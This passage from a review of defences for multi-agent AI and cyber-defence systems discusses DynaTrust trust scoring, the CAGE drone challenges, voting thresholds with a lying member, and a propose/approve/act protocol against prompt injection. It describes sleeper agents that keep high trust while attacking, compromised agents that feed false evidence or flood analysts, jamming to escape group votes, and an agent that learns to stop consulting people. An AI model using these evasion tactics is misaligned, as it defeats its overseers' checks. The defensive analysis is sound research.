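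Li and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on most of the chosen jurors being honest. A sleeper agent may well be among them, because it has behaved well and kept a high trust score.

DynaTrust was tested on teams of agents that write programs, using four existing team designs and five language models. The tests included five ordinary programming tasks for every malicious one. For comparison, a "zero-trust" version isolated an agent after a single failed check.

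| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero-trust | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7% of attacks. DynaTrust blocked slightly fewer attacks than zero-trust but let the teams complete far more of their work.

The last column counts ordinary tasks that the system mistook for attacks. It doesn't count healthy agents that the system isolated, and Li and colleagues give no figure for those. The 2.2% rate is low, but it would matter more where attacks are rare. In the test, about one flag in ten fell on an ordinary task, but if only one task in a hundred were malicious, about seven in ten would. Wrongful isolations should be rarer than wrongful flags, because an agent has to lose a lot of trust before the system isolates it. But an agent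 whose normal work looks suspicious, such as one that handles malware samples, could gradually lose enough trust to be isolated.

Waiting longer to remove a member also gives a real attacker more time. In one run of 100 turns, a sleeper agent attacked as early as turn 7 but stayed in the group until turn 69, when its trust fell to 0.23. The system could still block individual instructions during that time.

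### Whether a clean copy stays clean

In the same run, the replica blocked a new attack at turn 89. Discarding the memory is a good remedy if the attacker planted a false instruction there. It doesn't help if the trigger is built into the language model, or if the attacker got in through a document that any copy would misread in the same way. In those cases the replica has the same flaw as the original but starts with a clean trust record. Blue-17's overwriting also leaves two devices running identical agents that share every weakness.

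Some methods try to correct an agent without replacing it. The system in *Who's the Mole?* can remind a suspect of its proper role over several messages. This may help an agent that others have misled, but is unlikely to help if an attacker controls the agent. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's internal activity and makes the agent answer again. This method doesn't need the suspect's cooperation, but the defender needs access to the model's internals.

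### Drones that the defenders could not fully clean

In *Canaries and Whistles*, Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) studied the third CAGE challenge, a public contest in automated cyber defence that simulates 18 drones carrying messages after a disaster. An attacker hid malware in every drone's built-in software during manufacture. The malware can activate at random, take over its drone and attack others. The defenders can retake a drone, but they can't remove the malware, so it may take over the same drone again.

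Each drone had a defending program that could see only suspicious processes on its own drone, the positions of its neighbours and alerts about suspicious traffic. The alerts were unreliable. A drone on the route of a break-in attempt detected it only half the time and never detected eavesdropping. It also wrongly flagged a defender's attempt to retake another drone as an attack 15% of the time, so a healthy member could appear compromised when it was trying to repair a compromised one.

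Retaking a drone worked three-quarters of the time and used a tenth of the bandwidth of each drone along the route. Blocking a drone cut off traffic to it until someone lifted the block. The table shows average scores over 1,000 runs. A perfect score is 0, and a run in which every message failed would score −9,000.

| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| No malware present | −355 |
| Canary rules and learned policies together | −1,488 |
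| Canary rules | −1,578 |
| Learned policy with messages between drones | −6,745 |
| Remove intruders from own drone | −7,397 |
| The same, but retake suspect neighbours | −8,087 |
| No defence | −8,292 |
| Remove intruders, but block suspect neighbours | −8,312 |

Blocking suspects permanently was no better than having no defence, and it cancelled the benefit of removing intruders. The blocks probably broke up the network. A drone also had only one action per turn, so it could not remove an intruder while blocking a neighbour.

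The canary rules did much better. Every healthy drone broadcasts its identity at each step. If malware takes over a drone, its broadcasts stop. Its neighbours detect the silence, warn the others and usually block the drone until they have retaken it.

These expert rules far outperformed the purely learned policies. The best mixture, seven drones with expert rules and eleven with learned policies, scored 90 points higher than the rules alone. That lead is probably not due to chance, but it may be slightly inflated because Hicks and colleagues chose the best of several mixtures.

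The malware in the challenge never sent a false canary or accused a healthy drone. A real attacker could do both, and the 16-bit messages are too short to carry a useful signature. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to use the protocol against the defenders.

### What later challenges found

The fourth challenge, which Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues describe in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, moved to an office-style network with several defenders. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) call their learned defender the best in that challenge without hand-written rules, which suggests that entries with such rules did better. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) cites another entry in which an expert-written policy directing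 the others could beat jointly learned ones. Only one team succeeded in the separate AICA Challenge, and its agent used language models to make decisions but was built on the organisers' rule-based agent.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reran KEEP, the defender from King and colleagues, and a higher-scoring rival that combines expert rules with learning. The rival led by 51 points, mostly because it restored fewer machines. About 40 of those points came from a penalty that the simulator applies to every restoration, whether or not the machine needs it. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its restorations were correct. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning, though simpler programs already isolate machines without asking a person.

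### When the group cannot decide

The experiments on discussion showed that groups of agents can stall, so a group needs a default action for when it can't decide. Attackers will try to prevent a decision if the default helps them. Waiting helps an attacker whose malware is already running, and isolating the machine helps one who wants healthy machines offline. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that attackers manipulate monitoring data to create ambiguity, so that automated defences overreact or mistake normal activity for an attack.

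Blue-17's default is to act alone when nobody answers. This keeps a device defended when the radio fails, but it also lets an enemy remove the group's check on each agent by jamming the radio, so a compromised agent would face no vote.

The best default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Under the rule given earlier, the group should act when the probability of an attack is at least *a*/(*a* + *m*), where *a* is the loss from a false alarm and *m* is the loss from a miss. Suppose again that one event in twenty is an attack. The table shows the probability of an attack after a given number of alarms from the five detectors.

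| Alarms | All five healthy | One always votes against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Blocking a single outside connection for one minute does little harm. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold for blocking is about a 1% chance of an attack, and two alarms are enough. Shutting down a hospital server may delay treatment. If a needless shutdown is ten times as bad as leaving an infected server running, the threshold is 91%, and the group needs four alarms. These ratios are invented, but each action needs the same number of alarms with or without the liar. No single member can force or block either action, so the first premise still holds.

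When the group uses both quorums, its default response to two or three alarms is to block the connection briefly and leave the server running while it gathers more evidence. A liar can still prevent many shutdowns, but the group blocks 99.6% of intrusions at least briefly.

The liar can also cause 18.5% of harmless events to be briefly blocked, so blocks should expire automatically. Capping simultaneous blocks would limit the disruption further, but an attacker could use up the allowed blocks before starting the real attack.

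### Separating the power to propose, approve and act

A group can also divide an action among members so that none of them can complete it alone. Addington's *From Playbooks to Decisions* proposes a protocol with three roles. The Hunter looks for evidence and proposes an action. The Policy agent checks the proposal against written rules and, if it complies, signs a permission for that action. The Responder carries out the action only if it receives a valid permission. A language model may help interpret the rules, but only a conventional program can approve a proposal. Each decision leaves a signed record of the evidence, the rule and the action.

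The threat model allows an attacker to manipulate any one of the three roles. If the Hunter reads a malicious document and proposes deleting every file, the Policy agent blocks the deletion. In a simulated test, 100 such attempts against the Hunter caused no action that broke the rules. The extra messages added an average of 22 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the language model's work.

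Addington does not claim that the protocol solves prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in text that an agent reads), guarantees sound judgement by the Policy agent or prevents all malicious behaviour. A compromised Hunter could still offer false evidence that a healthy server is infected. If the rules allow isolating infected servers, the Policy agent may then sign a valid permission to isolate the healthy one.

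The other two roles are harder to contain, and the test did not include attacks on them. A compromised Responder already has access to the machines and can act without permission unless the machines check the signature themselves. A compromised Policy agent could approve harmful actions. Addington also requires the Hunter's signature in one passage but makes it optional in another. Requiring it would stop the Policy agent from inventing a proposal and approving it alone.

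Like a unanimity rule, the protocol lets any one role prevent a necessary action by refusing to cooperate. It is therefore better suited to shutting down a hospital server than to imposing a brief block.

### Waiting for a person

Human approval adds a check from outside the group, but the malware may keep running while the analyst decides. Suppose that a needless shutdown does as much harm as 60 minutes of a real intrusion, and that the analyst always decides correctly. If the probability of an attack is *p*, waiting *t* minutes has an expected harm of *pt*, while shutting down at once has an expected harm of 60(1 − *p*). With three alarms from healthy detectors, waiting is better if the analyst answers within about 18 minutes. With four alarms, the limit is six seconds. Human approval is therefore most useful when the evidence is mixed. If a brief block prevents nine tenths of the damage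 during the wait, the group can wait ten times as long.

A compromised member can waste the analyst's attention. If the group sends only cases with exactly three alarms for approval, 10,000 harmless events a day produce about 11 such cases in a healthy group and 135 in a group with one compromised member. An analyst with so many cases may start approving them without looking closely. Even a careful analyst may see only the evidence the members supply.

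In Addington's protocol, people review decisions afterwards, so the review causes no delay but can't prevent a mistake. Two analysts took an average of 4.9 seconds to find the evidence and the rule behind a decision with the signed records, compared with 8.6 seconds with ordinary logs. The test did not measure whether they could recognize a wrong decision.

De Lucia and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person when its confidence is low or moderate. In their scenario, the agent Blue-17 asks, but the enemy has disrupted the link. They also warn that an agent that learns from experience might conclude that asking is usually fruitless and stop doing it.
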